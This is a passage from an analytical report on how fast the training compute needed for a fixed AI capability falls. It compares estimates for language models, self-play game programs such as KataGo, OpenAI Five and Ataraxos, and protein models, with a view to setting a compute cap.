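These totals give different annual efficiency factors for the same eleven years of research. At 10^16 FLOP the factor is about 1.3, a halving time of around two and a half years. At 10^22 FLOP it is 2.1, a halving time of about eleven months. Because the rate depends on the amount of compute, it means little unless that amount is given.

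The measured rate of progress also depends on which older system serves as the reference. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year, each time with more compute. Measured against LSTMs, its efficiency appears to grow by 63% a year, because the transformer's advantage widens as the runs get bigger. Measured against ordinary dense transformers, it is always twice as efficient, so the growth rate is zero. Researchers who measure against old systems could therefore keep finding rapid progress long after new algorithms stopped appearing.

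Part of what looks like yearly progress in algorithms may therefore come from the growth of training runs, which Gundlach and colleagues put at 4.1-fold a year. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates this with two simple formulas. Forecasters usually assume

capability = A × T

where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. With T fixed, capability still rises as fast as A. An extreme alternative is

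capability = min(A, T) × T

where better algorithms help only until A reaches T. If compute then stops growing, so does capability, however good the algorithms become. A cap that stopped runs from growing might slow measured progress for this reason.

The evidence against the first formula is not conclusive, though *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* treats it that way. The experiments took three days on eight older GPUs, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs stayed below 10^17 FLOP. The headline result is about five powers of ten beyond that, so small errors in the slopes become large errors in the result. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% smaller or larger, with the curves still matching the measurements at 10^16 FLOP, the total gain could be as low as 485-fold or as high as 35,860-fold.

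The comparison may also be unfair to LSTMs. Researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers well and published little about scaling LSTMs, so tuning LSTMs more carefully might narrow the gap. The finding that transformers gain more from extra compute is better supported than the exact numbers, and earlier research on speech models found the same. It is less clear that scale dependence explains most of the progress in language models, especially after 2023, when the experiments end.

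The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, provides a check on the results for small models. Entrants use the same data and eight H100s to train a model of about 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, to a fixed loss as fast as possible. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (2026), Gundlach estimated the FLOP used for each record and found that nearly all the time saved came from using fewer of them. Combined with earlier progress since GPT-2, the records give an annual efficiency factor of about 1.6 from 2019 to 2026. The laboratory experiments, interpolated to 10^18 FLOP, also give about 1.6.

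The match is partly luck, because for 2019 to 2023, the years that both cover, the experiments predict a total gain of 2.85-fold and the speedrun trend implies 6.8-fold. Gundlach suspects that the experiments missed some innovations and that some contest tricks work only on this benchmark or at this size. Contest records are also likely to improve faster than ordinary training, because many people are trying to optimise one small task. A speedrun rate of only 1.6-fold a year is therefore fairly good evidence that small training runs, with their data held fixed, have improved less than 3-fold a year.

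### Faster rates from benchmark scores

Loss on Wikipedia text is a narrow measure of what a language model can do. Recent studies use benchmarks, which are sets of questions or tasks in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and most find faster progress.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with the problem that models soon score close to 100% on any one benchmark. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale. A model is expected to get half marks on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability, and more as its capability rises above that. They then assumed that

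capability = k × ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since the models in each generation share a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so a year of progress was worth as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

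That result depends heavily on k, which comes from just 12 models. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues could not explain why. Across the three generations, the confidence intervals run from 1 to 50. If they follow the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9. They also had too little data to test whether the savings depend on scale, so they assume that a year of progress saves the same proportion at every size.

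Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, used more models (809, released between October 2022 and March 2025) but only one main benchmark, MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They separated the effects of compute, release date and developer. Between early 2023 and late 2024, improvements shared across the field cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5, or roughly 3.5 per year. The rate depends on the task even among language models, and on a test of difficult mathematics problems the factor was 11.

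Individual models also vary widely around the field-wide average. Models at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of their compute as those at the 10th, after allowing for release date and developer. Mertens and colleagues also found that the smallest training run able to reach a modest score of 15%, corrected for guessing, shrank 50-fold among major developers over the period. It fell from about 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 FLOP, from above the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold to below it. With small developers included, it shrank nearly 8,000-fold. The most efficient developer matters more to a regulator than the average one, because that developer will be the first to reach a dangerous capability under the cap.

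The highest prominent estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which Aaron Scher, first author of the MIRI draft, published on LessWrong in December 2025. Catch-up progress is the rate at which the training compute needed to match an existing capability falls for later developers. Scher grouped models from March 2023 to September 2025 by their scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score level, he drew a line through the models that set a new record for the least training compute. Averaging the slopes with weights he chose gives a 57-fold reduction in compute per year, which he rounds to 60, so the compute needed halves about every two months. The median slope gives a 16-fold reduction per year, or a halving about every three months.

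Scher's own best estimate is 20 rather than 60, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. His method is sensitive to unusual models, and the rates at different score levels ranged from 2 to 30,000 a year. The highest rate is measured starting from Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less, and as Scher says, algorithms did not improve tenfold in a week. Still, one pair of models suggests a high rate. The Chinese model Qwen3-30B-A3B came out only seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B and scored better with about a tenth of the training compute.

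Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, argued in the comments that two inefficient models, Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, were largely responsible for the result. When Scher removed both, the weighted figure fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16. Shah withdrew the objection but still thought the method overestimates progress, because newer models are more likely to have been trained for the benchmarks or on their questions, and because many reason at length before answering, which replaces training compute with inference compute. He agreed, however, that 3 was too low for catch-up progress. For the following year, he forecast a reduction of about 13-fold for one score level, while Scher forecast 20-fold.

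The latest published overall rate seems to be Epoch AI's from February 2026, a best guess of 10× a year with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. It covers both pre-training and post-training. Later work mostly repeats older numbers. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites a range of 3× to 60×, and Tadepalli still used the halving time of 8.4 months in October.

### Better data and distillation

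Much of the measured progress may come from sources other than algorithms in the usual sense. Steven Byrnes argues in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that, apart from the transformer and the corrected split between parameters and data, changes to the core learning method have probably cut training compute by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. Byrnes, who says he has no experience training language models, attributes the halving time of about eight months mostly to scale dependence. He thinks the rest of the improvement comes largely from better data and from distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one.

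Byrnes tests this on nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat seven years later cost $73, a 600-fold fall. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better use of the hardware for 2.5 and better data for 8. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of operations, so if the guess is right, the FLOP requirement fell 40-fold, or by a factor of 1.7 a year, and better data contributed more than better algorithms.

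Gundlach is less convinced that the data improved so much. GPT-2's developers trained it on the same text many times, which wastes compute, and they didn't yet know how much text a model of that size needed. Allowing for this, Gundlach thinks better text reduced the compute needed by a factor of 2 to 4. Counting both better text and better use of it raises the speedrun's annual factor from 1.6 to about 2.2.

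Distillation can save far more. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, a 2019 model that kept 97% of a larger model's performance with 3% of its training compute. Ho and colleagues tried to leave distilled models out, although developers often don't disclose whether they used the technique. Scher kept them in, because developers who are catching up will normally use whatever models already exist. Scher's choice is better for predicting what someone could train under a cap, as long as stronger models remain available to distill from. If the cap also keeps those models from being built or shared, his rate is too high.

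Savings from better algorithms and savings from better data both let a stronger model fit under a cap on FLOP. The source of the savings matters a great deal, however, when someone applies the language-model rate to another domain, because better web text and answers copied from a stronger chatbot are of little use for training a model of proteins.

For general language models near 10^24 FLOP, the benchmark studies support an annual efficiency factor between 3.5 and 16, so the MIRI draft's factor of 3 is probably too low. It is probably too high, though, for small runs on fixed data. The table lists the main estimates, with each source's range in brackets where it gives one.

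| Source | Annual efficiency factor | Method | Period | Compute range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | 3.9 | Two translation systems with equal scores | 2014–2017 | Level of one 2014 system |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 2.7 (1.8–6.3) | Formula fitted to losses of 231 models | 2012–2023 | Eight powers of ten, with one rate for all |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 1.3 | Small experiments and estimates from other research | 2012–2023 | 10^16 FLOP |
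| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | The same, extrapolated | 2012–2023 | 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Gundlach | 1.6, or 2.2 with data gains | Speedrun records at a fixed model size | 2019–2026 | About 10^18 FLOP |
| Mertens and colleagues | About 3.5 | Regression on MMLU-Pro scores | Early 2023 to late 2024 | Small models to the largest, with one rate for all |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 (1–50) | Combined benchmark scale | Up to 2025 | One rate for all sizes |
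| Scher | 16 (median) or 57 (weighted) | Least compute used at each score level | 2023–2025 | Models with public compute estimates |
| Epoch AI | 10 (2–50) | Judgement based on earlier studies | As of early 2026 | Not specified |

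## Game-playing systems: large drops in cost soon after a first success

Language and image models learn mostly from data that people have produced. Many of the strongest game-playing programs instead produce their own data by playing against themselves, which researchers call self-play. Playing those games sometimes takes far more computation than learning from them. Developers can therefore reduce the computation used for playing as well as for learning, and they have reported large, sudden reductions.

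### Where the compute goes in self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by a method that later programs copied. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move in a training game, the program builds a tree of promising lines of play and uses the network to judge each new position. This search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves the search favoured, and its estimates towards the actual results. The cycle starts from random play and repeats, because a better network makes the next search stronger.

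*Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo, an open-source Go program, in enough detail to show where the compute goes. For most of its run, KataGo searched up to 1,000 positions on a quarter of its turns and up to 200 on the rest, and it learned only from the turns with the larger search. Each training example therefore took up to 1,000 + 3 × 200 = 1,600 network evaluations to produce. Learning from an example once takes about as much compute as three evaluations, so a cap that counted only the learning would miss nearly all of the compute.

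Search also continues after training, during play. A weaker network that searches for longer can play as well as a stronger one that searches briefly, so compute used during play, which a cap on training compute doesn't cover, can replace some of the training. Any comparison of training compute therefore has to hold the amount of search fixed, as Wu did by letting both programs search the same number of positions per move or for the same time.

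### Go and Dota 2

AlphaGo Zero showed in 2017 that a program could reach superhuman strength at Go without human games to learn from. Hernandez and Brown estimate that AlphaZero matched it about a year later with 8 times less compute. AlphaZero's whole run used an estimated 4.4 times less, and it caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

4.4 × 700,000 / 390,000 ≈ 8

The other early comparison comes from Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. OpenAI Five, the system that beat the world champions, trained for ten months. During that time, the game's makers changed the rules about every two weeks, and OpenAI kept changing its own software. After each change, OpenAI's engineers adapted the existing network instead of starting again. They then trained a second system, Rerun, from scratch on the final version of the game and software. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep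 Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Rerun took two months and about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a fifth of the original's compute, and won over 98% of its games against OpenAI Five.

Much of this fivefold saving may not come from better algorithms. OpenAI used part of the original's compute to learn versions of the game that were later replaced, and Hernandez and Brown say it is hard to determine how much. OpenAI also could not have trained Rerun first, because its design depended on what the engineers learned during those ten months. But a later developer who knows those lessons can use Rerun's design from the start, and the compute that developer needs matters as much to a regulator as the compute the first developer needed.

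KataGo's reduction in compute was much larger. ELF OpenGo, Facebook's open copy of AlphaZero, had used 2,000 NVIDIA V100 chips for about two weeks, or 74 GPU-years. KataGo surpassed it after 19 days on about 27 V100s, or 1.4 GPU-years, which is roughly a fiftieth as much. Wu also compared the two by number of network evaluations, weighted by network size, and again got a factor of about 50. KataGo used about a tenth as much compute as Leela Zero, a Go program that volunteers had trained over several years.

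To find out which techniques saved compute, Wu removed them one at a time in runs of about two days and measured how much longer the program took to reach the same strength.

| Technique | Saving | Specific to Go? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching thoroughly on only some turns | 1.37 | No |
| Forcing the search to try unlikely moves, then leaving failed tries out of the training data | 1.25 | No |
| Letting the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 | No |
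| Predicting the opponent's reply | 1.30 | No |
| Predicting the score and who will own each point | 1.65 | Yes |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | 1.55 | Yes |

The factors multiply to 9.1, with the general techniques contributing a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. That leaves a factor of more than 5 unexplained. Wu suspects that the short tests understate the benefit of several techniques, because it was still growing when the tests ended, and that differences in engineering explain some of the rest. The product of 9.1 is also uncertain, because the savings may overlap, as they did in the language-model experiments.

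KataGo's 2019 run would have been below the MIRI draft's monitoring threshold of 10^22 FLOP. Even at the V100's full rated speed of 125 trillion operations a second, it would have used at most 5.5 × 10^21 FLOP. ELF OpenGo would have passed the threshold at a tenth of that speed. KataGo's developers then used much of the saved compute to train a stronger program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) puts a later run at 6,730 V100-days, 13 times the 2019 figure, and an even later version at about 15,900 or more. Those runs probably exceeded the threshold.

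### Why short intervals give absurd annual rates

To turn a saving by a factor R over m months into an annual efficiency factor, one calculates

g = R^(12/m)

OpenAI says on its website that Rerun came three months after the original. A fivefold saving in three months is equivalent to a 5^4 = 625-fold saving per year. Hernandez and Brown's paper gives the interval as two months, which makes the annual saving 25 times larger, at 5^6 = 15,625-fold.

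A regulator who adopted even the lower figure would cut a cap of 10^24 FLOP to 1.6 × 10^21 after one year and 2.6 × 10^18 after two. A single H100 at full speed performs 2.6 × 10^18 operations in about 43 minutes.

The formula assumes that progress continues at the same pace, which there is little reason to expect here. OpenAI could save the compute spent training on obsolete versions of Dota 2 only once. The problem is even clearer with KataGo, because the papers on KataGo and ELF OpenGo both date from 2019. With so little time between the two programs, the formula can turn a 50-fold reduction in compute into almost any annual rate, depending on the exact interval used.

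Hernandez and Brown warn that the Go and Dota 2 results cover short periods and mostly reflect the work of single research groups, so they aren't comparable with the image and translation figures. They also point out that the long-run averages could stay high with little further progress. The compute needed for Go fell eightfold in the first year. If it fell only another threefold over the next five years, the total reduction would be 24-fold in six years, or a factor of 1.7 a year, which is about the same as their figure for image recognition.

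Bursts like these result partly from how research proceeds. OpenAI describes a first stage in which a new capability takes a great deal of compute, and a second in which refinements greatly reduce the amount needed. Developers trying to do something for the first time have little reason to save compute. The fixed-performance method also excludes any progress made before the first success. Hernandez and Brown guess that DQN, DeepMind's early system for Atari video games, might have needed over 1,000 times more compute than AlphaGo to reach AlphaGo's level at Go.

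For setting a compute cap, the size of the first drop in compute after a success is more useful than any yearly rate, because a smooth annual reduction leaves too little margin for a sudden drop. If a system just above the cap shows a dangerous ability, a regulator should allow for the possibility that others will soon reproduce it with a fifth of the compute, or much less.

### Dorner's longer record counts game frames

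*Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) covers several years of work by many groups on reinforcement learning, the family of methods that includes self-play. Dorner collected published training curves for 57 Atari games and for simulated robots that learn to walk or run. He used them to find how many frames, or moments of play, each system needed to reach a fixed score.

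Sample efficiency on Atari doubled every 10 to 18 months, depending on the score. For simulated robots, it doubled every 5 to 24 months in systems given exact positions and speeds, and every 4 to 9 months in systems given images. Progress was uneven here as well. Atari systems hardly improved in 2016, and the best result of 2018 on the full set of games was still the best in 2020.

These rates don't measure progress in training compute, because larger networks and repeated learning from the same frames reduce the number of frames needed but take more compute per frame. Developers also had little reason to save frames, because simulators produce them cheaply. Dorner cites one that delivers a billion for $25. From 2015, even as sample efficiency improved, the largest number of frames that any project used per Atari game rose from 200 million to 90 billion, doubling about every seven months.

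### Stratego for less than $8,000

Stratego is a board game in which each player has 40 pieces and hides their ranks from the opponent. Ordinary search works badly because the full position is hidden from the program. DeepMind (2022) judged that search could not scale to the game and built DeepNash without it. DeepNash reached the all-time top three on Gravon, the largest online Stratego site.

*Superhuman AI for Stratego Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning and Test-Time Search* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, November 2025) reported a far stronger program, Ataraxos, that cost a few thousand dollars to train. According to the paper, earlier efforts costing millions had not produced play at the level of the top humans. Ataraxos played 20 games against the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer, winning 15, drawing four and losing one, according to the Ataraxos game archive. The program's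 strategy stayed the same throughout the series, so Niemeijer could look for weaknesses in it as he played.

Ataraxos brought search back by adding a second network that estimates which hidden pieces are where, so the program searches only plausible arrangements. InternetUA's *ШІ Ataraxos переміг багаторазового чемпіона світу зі Stratego* (2026) reports that training used 16 GPUs for a week, plus four GPUs for four days for the second network, a total of 128 GPU-days. Actu Alt Plus' *Stratego, l’IA Ataraxos bat le champion pour 8 000 dollars* (2026) puts the cost at under $8,000, or about $2.60 per GPU-hour. Neither article names the chip or gives a FLOP total. If the chips were H100s, the run could have used at most 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and at the usual 30–50% of full speed it would have stayed below the monitoring threshold.

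Ataraxos and DeepNash can be compared only on cost. If DeepNash cost at least a million dollars to train, the training cost fell at least 125-fold in the three and a half years between the two papers. Some of that drop may reflect cheaper computing, and Sokota and colleagues also wrote a simulator that plays millions of moves a second on GPUs. But Ataraxos plays much better than DeepNash, so the cost of matching DeepNash probably fell further. Ataraxos also relies partly on search during play, which the training cost doesn't include.

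InternetUA reports that Ataraxos needed about 34 times fewer training games than DeepNash. This means sample efficiency doubled every eight months over the same period, close to the rates Dorner found. However, this compares only two systems and gives little information about how much compute each game took.

### A cheap first success in Generals.io

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players build armies on a map they can only partly see. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program for seven days on four GPUs. It ranked first in all ten weekly tables during two months on the public ladder, and it beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. An earlier program by Straka and Schmid reached only the top 25, even though it used recorded human games and hand-designed rewards, which the new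 program does without. An efficiency factor cannot be calculated without a compute figure for the earlier program, but the result shows that a first superhuman success can take little compute.

Straka and colleagues give no FLOP total, though they publish enough detail to estimate one. The network has 15.35 million parameters and takes in each position as 67 tokens, so one evaluation costs about

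2 × (1.535 × 10^7) × 67 ≈ 2.1 × 10^9 FLOP

In each round of training, every GPU evaluates about 524,000 positions to play the games. It then trains on a quarter of them, using three times as much compute per position, so playing takes more than half of the total compute. If each round took nine seconds, as in single-GPU tests, the whole run used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the monitoring threshold.

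The program learns only from the quarter of moves whose results differed most from its predictions, because it learns little from the many positions in games that one side has already won. A round takes nine seconds, compared with 20 if the program learned from every move. This filtering roughly doubled compute efficiency but barely changed sample efficiency. Filtered and unfiltered runs improved about equally fast when compared at the same number of frames, but after 24 hours the filtered runs were 150 to 250 points ahead on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four.

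Another test suggests that human guidance helps less as training continues. Programs that also received hand-designed rewards for intermediate progress led the others by 150 Elo points after 24 hours and by 90 after 48. Straka and colleagues expect the gap to keep narrowing. By contrast, the transformer's advantage over older language models grew with compute, so a small test can overstate or understate a method's advantage at larger scale.

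### From games to language models

Some of these methods work across many games. MIT's *In game theory, generalists sometimes win out over specialists* describes research on policy-gradient methods, a general family of algorithms that make successful actions more likely. Straka and colleagues cite evidence that, with careful tuning, these methods do as well as or better than algorithms built on game theory in games with hidden information, where researchers had long assumed they would do worse. Both Ataraxos and the Generals.io program use policy-gradient methods. Sokota and colleagues also applied the Ataraxos design to other games, and it beat three world champions at a shorter form of Stratego.

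Other savings depend on the game. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) points out that KataGo's split between thorough and quick searches suits long Go games but may not suit chess. Even where the method is general, the finished program is narrow, as with KataGo, which only plays Go.

Developers also use policy-gradient methods to train language models, but nobody seems to have measured how much compute the techniques from games save there. Filtering looks like one of the more promising techniques, because language models also make many attempts at tasks that are far too easy or far too hard. Faster simulators look less useful, because running the language model takes the most compute. Choosing one player's moves in an average Generals.io training game of about 730 turns takes about 1.5 × 10^12 FLOP. A dense language model with 70 billion parameters needs about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP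 to write a 10,000-token answer, nearly a thousand times more.

Games also have exact rules and an undisputed winner. Straka and colleagues replayed 10,000 recorded games in their simulator, and it matched the real game on every square at every turn. Computer programs and formal proofs are nearly as clear-cut because software can check them automatically, but most of what people ask of a language model has no such test. Outside computers, Dorner notes, processes are often too hard to simulate, and trials are slow and expensive. In those cases, a developer can't simply use more compute to produce more data.

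## Biological and other scientific models: little measurement, and data as the main limit

Unlike Go programs, protein models can't generate most of their training data. They learn from laboratory measurements and from sequences that biologists read from living things. This makes efficiency hard to measure in biology, and few people have tried. In existing comparisons, newer protein models roughly match older ones using anywhere from less than 1/200 of the training compute to three times as much.

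### What the models learn from and how researchers score them

Protein language models work much like the models that write text. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, and the models usually treat each amino acid as one token. Some learn to predict the next amino acid. Others, including Meta's widely used ESM-2 family from 2022, learn to fill in hidden ones. Most of the training sequences come from public databases such as UniRef. DNA language models learn the same way from genetic sequences.

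Structure predictors, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2, predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence. They learn from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of experimentally determined shapes, and sometimes also from earlier models' predictions. The biomedical research organisation Biohub trained its predictor ESMFold2 on both. Weather models such as GraphCast, also from Google DeepMind, learn from reanalyses, which combine past observations and physical simulation into a continuous record of the atmosphere. Other physics models learn from the output of conventional simulators.

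Researchers commonly test protein language models in at least three ways. Perplexity, the exponential of the loss, measures how uncertain a model is about a hidden amino acid. A model that treats all 20 amino acids as equally likely has a perplexity of 20, and lower is better. ProteinGym collects laboratory measurements of how mutations affect proteins. The model ranks the mutants by the probability it assigns to their sequences, and the score is the correlation between that ranking and the measured one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For contact precision, the model predicts which amino acids far apart in the chain are in contact in the folded protein, and the score is the share of predicted contacts that are correct.

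Researchers test structure predictors by comparing their predictions with newly determined shapes, often in a regular contest called CASP. They test weather models by measuring forecast errors in years left out of the training data.

### Growth in compute is not growth in efficiency

The best-documented trend in biological AI is that training runs are getting bigger. Epoch AI tracked the four largest models of each type over time and found that training compute has grown about 3.7-fold a year since May 2021 for protein language models (interval 2.0 to 6.0) and 2.2-fold a year since May 2022 for specialised models such as AlphaFold (interval 1.1 to 7.4). Growth used to be faster. In early 2024, Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* estimated that it had averaged 8- to 10-fold a year over the previous six years, and Villalobos and Atanasov later dated the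 slowdown to about 2021.

None of these figures is an annual efficiency factor. A developer who trains the same design each year with 3.7 times as much compute as the year before has an efficiency factor of 1. A regulator can use growth in compute to predict when protein models will reach a cap, but not to decide how fast the cap should fall.

The growth rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI had compute estimates for only 163 of 361 models, and it based the two trends on 18 and 17 of those. When it tracked the ten largest models instead of the four largest, estimated growth was 2.7-fold for protein language models and 4.3-fold for specialised ones. This reverses which group grew faster, and both intervals then include a decline in compute.

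In 2026 Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 biological models released since September 2024. Only a small subset of the models have compute estimates, partly because the designs vary too much for any rule of thumb to cover them. The estimates range from 10^17 FLOP (about five minutes on an A100 at full speed) to 10^24 FLOP. Epoch AI judges that the availability and quality of data limit progress more than compute does.

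About one model in five (253) is a fine-tuned version of an existing model, and 58 of those build on ESM-2. Fine-tuning ESM-2 may take very little compute, but the result also depends on the compute Meta used to train it. Counting that earlier compute can change an efficiency estimate more than any improvement in the algorithm.

### Plenty of sequences, but few measurements

Raw sequences are plentiful. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that public databases held about 7 billion distinct protein sequences, roughly ten times as many as the leading models had used. One large database of proteins from environmental samples was growing by 20% a year. Ali Madani of Profluent, a company that develops protein language models, told Fortune in 2025 that such companies are not close to exhausting the available data. Experimentally determined structures are much rarer. The Protein Data Bank held about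 213,000 and was growing by 6.5% a year.

Training on more protein sequences doesn't reliably make a model better at predicting the effects of mutations. *Scaling and Data Saturation in Protein Language Models* (Spinner, DeBenedictis and Hudson, 2025) compared 14 copies of one small model, AMPLIFY, each trained on the UniRef database from a different year between 2011 and 2024. The ProteinGym score rose and fell from year to year, and it dropped between 2018 and 2021 although the database kept growing. The best copy scored 0.38. Adding a simple statistical model trained on a tenth of the laboratory measurements raised the score to 0.52, but that test was lenient because mutations at the same position could appear in both the training and the test data.

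They also examined one bacterial enzyme, β-lactamase, for which four laboratory datasets exist. The correlation between predictions from sequences alone and the laboratory measurements rose from about 0.25 for the 2011 model to more than 0.6 for later ones. A statistical model trained on just one of the laboratory datasets reached about 0.6 on the others, whichever year's AMPLIFY it used. One experiment therefore helped about as much as a decade of sequence collection. But the four experiments tested nearly the same mutations, so the result partly reflects agreement between laboratories and doesn't show that one dataset would help as much with an enzyme nobody has measured.

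Larger models don't solve the problem either. The blogger arogozhnikov (2026) reports in a review that, in several model families, ProteinGym scores level off above about a billion parameters and decline above five billion. Larger models usually have lower perplexity, but this doesn't reliably improve their predictions about function.

On other tests, larger models still do better. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* reports that the contact precision of ESM C, a successor to ESM-2, improved steadily with compute up to six billion parameters. *Biology has scaling laws too*, from the investors' newsletter Air Street Press, reports that the loss of Profluent's ProGen3 kept falling predictably with more compute. ProGen3's ProteinGym results are less impressive, according to arogozhnikov. They often peaked at around three billion parameters, but usually kept improving with size once Profluent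 had tuned the models on laboratory data. Data therefore seem to limit predictions of function more than compute does, though compute may still matter a good deal for predicting shape.

ESM-2 probably had too little varied data. *Training Compute-Optimal Protein Language Models* (Cheng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that its developers trained it on the same sequences about 45 times, whereas developers of text models usually make one pass or a few through their data. When Cheng and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on a similar dataset, it began to memorise the sequences. They prevented this by adding proteins from environmental samples, which brought the dataset to 939 million sequences.

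### How data and built-in knowledge replace compute

Protein sequence alignments are among the most effective substitutes for a large model. An alignment lines up related proteins from many organisms so that corresponding positions form columns. If two columns tend to change together, the amino acids at those positions probably touch in the folded protein. A plain protein language model has to learn such patterns and store them in its parameters. A model that receives an alignment can get them from its input, so it can be much smaller. According to arogozhnikov, even simple methods that combine alignments with structures predict the effects of mutations better than language models with billions of parameters.

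This approach moves some of the computation from training to use, because the user has to search a database for related sequences each time. That search does not count toward a cap on training compute. The approach also works poorly for a protein with few known relatives.

Geometry can help in a similar way. ProSST, which led the ProteinGym ranking when arogozhnikov wrote, uses a protein's shape as well as its sequence. For each amino acid, it receives a summary of the 40 nearest neighbours in space, so it doesn't have to infer from the sequence which parts lie close together. Its best version has only about 110 million parameters. But its developers trained it on 18.8 million structures predicted by AlphaFold, so its low training compute doesn't include the compute used for AlphaFold.

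VespaG adds a tiny network on top of ESM-2, trained to reproduce statistics calculated from alignments. arogozhnikov ranks it best among models that need only a sequence. Training the added network should take very little compute, but it requires an already trained ESM-2.

Some of the best data are private. Teran (2026), in *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, calls data a critical bottleneck and describes companies turning to proprietary datasets to get around it. Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company, reported large gains from data and methods that it has not published, so outsiders can't tell how much of those gains came from algorithms.

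These substitutes cause a problem for the fixed-performance method. If a sequence-only model stops improving above a billion parameters, no amount of extra compute will bring it up to ProSST's score, so the measured saving would be infinite. Hard ImageNet targets cause a less extreme version of the same problem.

### Small protein models against ESM-2 and ProtBERT

*ProtModernBERT*, from October 2026, contains the most direct comparison. Researchers at Multiverse Computing rebuilt ProtBERT, a protein model from 2021, with components from recent text models. They put the new model's training compute at 5.8 × 10^20 FLOP, compared with 6.0 × 10^21 for ProtBERT. The new model scores 0.373 on ProteinGym, and ProtBERT scores 0.376. This is a tenfold reduction in training compute over about five years, or an annual efficiency factor of 1.6.

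The compute figure is doubtful, however. The new model has 140 million parameters and trained on 137 billion tokens, so the usual rule gives

6 × (1.4 × 10^8) × (1.37 × 10^11) ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP

which is only a fifth of the published number. The hardware points the other way. The final run used 96 A100s for 20 hours at a reported 48% of full speed, which comes to 1.0 × 10^21 FLOP. Depending on which figure is right, the saving over ProtBERT is anywhere from 6-fold to 52-fold.

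Most of the saving also seems to have come early. ESM2-150M, a small member of the 2022 ESM-2 family, took about 9 × 10^20 FLOP and scores 0.387, higher than ProtBERT or ProtModernBERT. The compute needed to match ProtBERT's score therefore fell nearly sevenfold in about a year. If the published figure for ProtModernBERT is right, it fell by another factor of 1.6 over the next four years, or only 1.1 per year.

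To separate the effect of design from that of training data, the researchers trained each network directly on the final tasks, without pre-training on protein sequences. ProtBERT then did much worse than the newer designs at predicting local structure, so the newer components help. ESM2-150M's lead over ProtModernBERT largely disappeared, which suggests that the lead came from its pre-training, which used 7.5 times as many tokens. The researchers accept that they can't fully separate better design from better data.

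AMPLIFY, which the Canadian institute Mila built with the drug company Amgen, gives a larger saving over a shorter period. Mila's *Is Bigger Always Better?* reports that the 350-million-parameter version competes with the largest ESM-2, which has 15 billion parameters, and beats it on some tasks. This version took 17 times less compute to train than that ESM-2 model. The two appeared about two years apart, in 2022 and 2024, so the saving would be a factor of 4.1 per year. Mila credits techniques from recent text models and the correction of biases in the training data. Data quality clearly mattered, as AMPLIFY's biggest improvements coincide with the largest clean-ups of the underlying database, according to arogozhnikov.

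But the largest ESM-2 is a poor baseline. In the *ProtModernBERT* tests, ESM2-150M often did better than AMPLIFY-350M, although it used a fifth of the training compute. For those tasks, a developer in 2022 could have chosen a smaller ESM-2 and saved more compute than AMPLIFY did. Much of the 17-fold saving may therefore come from avoiding an oversized model.

A comparison with ESM C shows no saving in training compute at all. EvolutionaryScale reports that its 300-million-parameter version, from 2024, matches the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 at predicting contacts. ESM-2's developers trained on about 1.02 trillion tokens, counting repeats, so the older model took

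6 × (6.5 × 10^8) × (1.02 × 10^12) ≈ 4.0 × 10^21 FLOP

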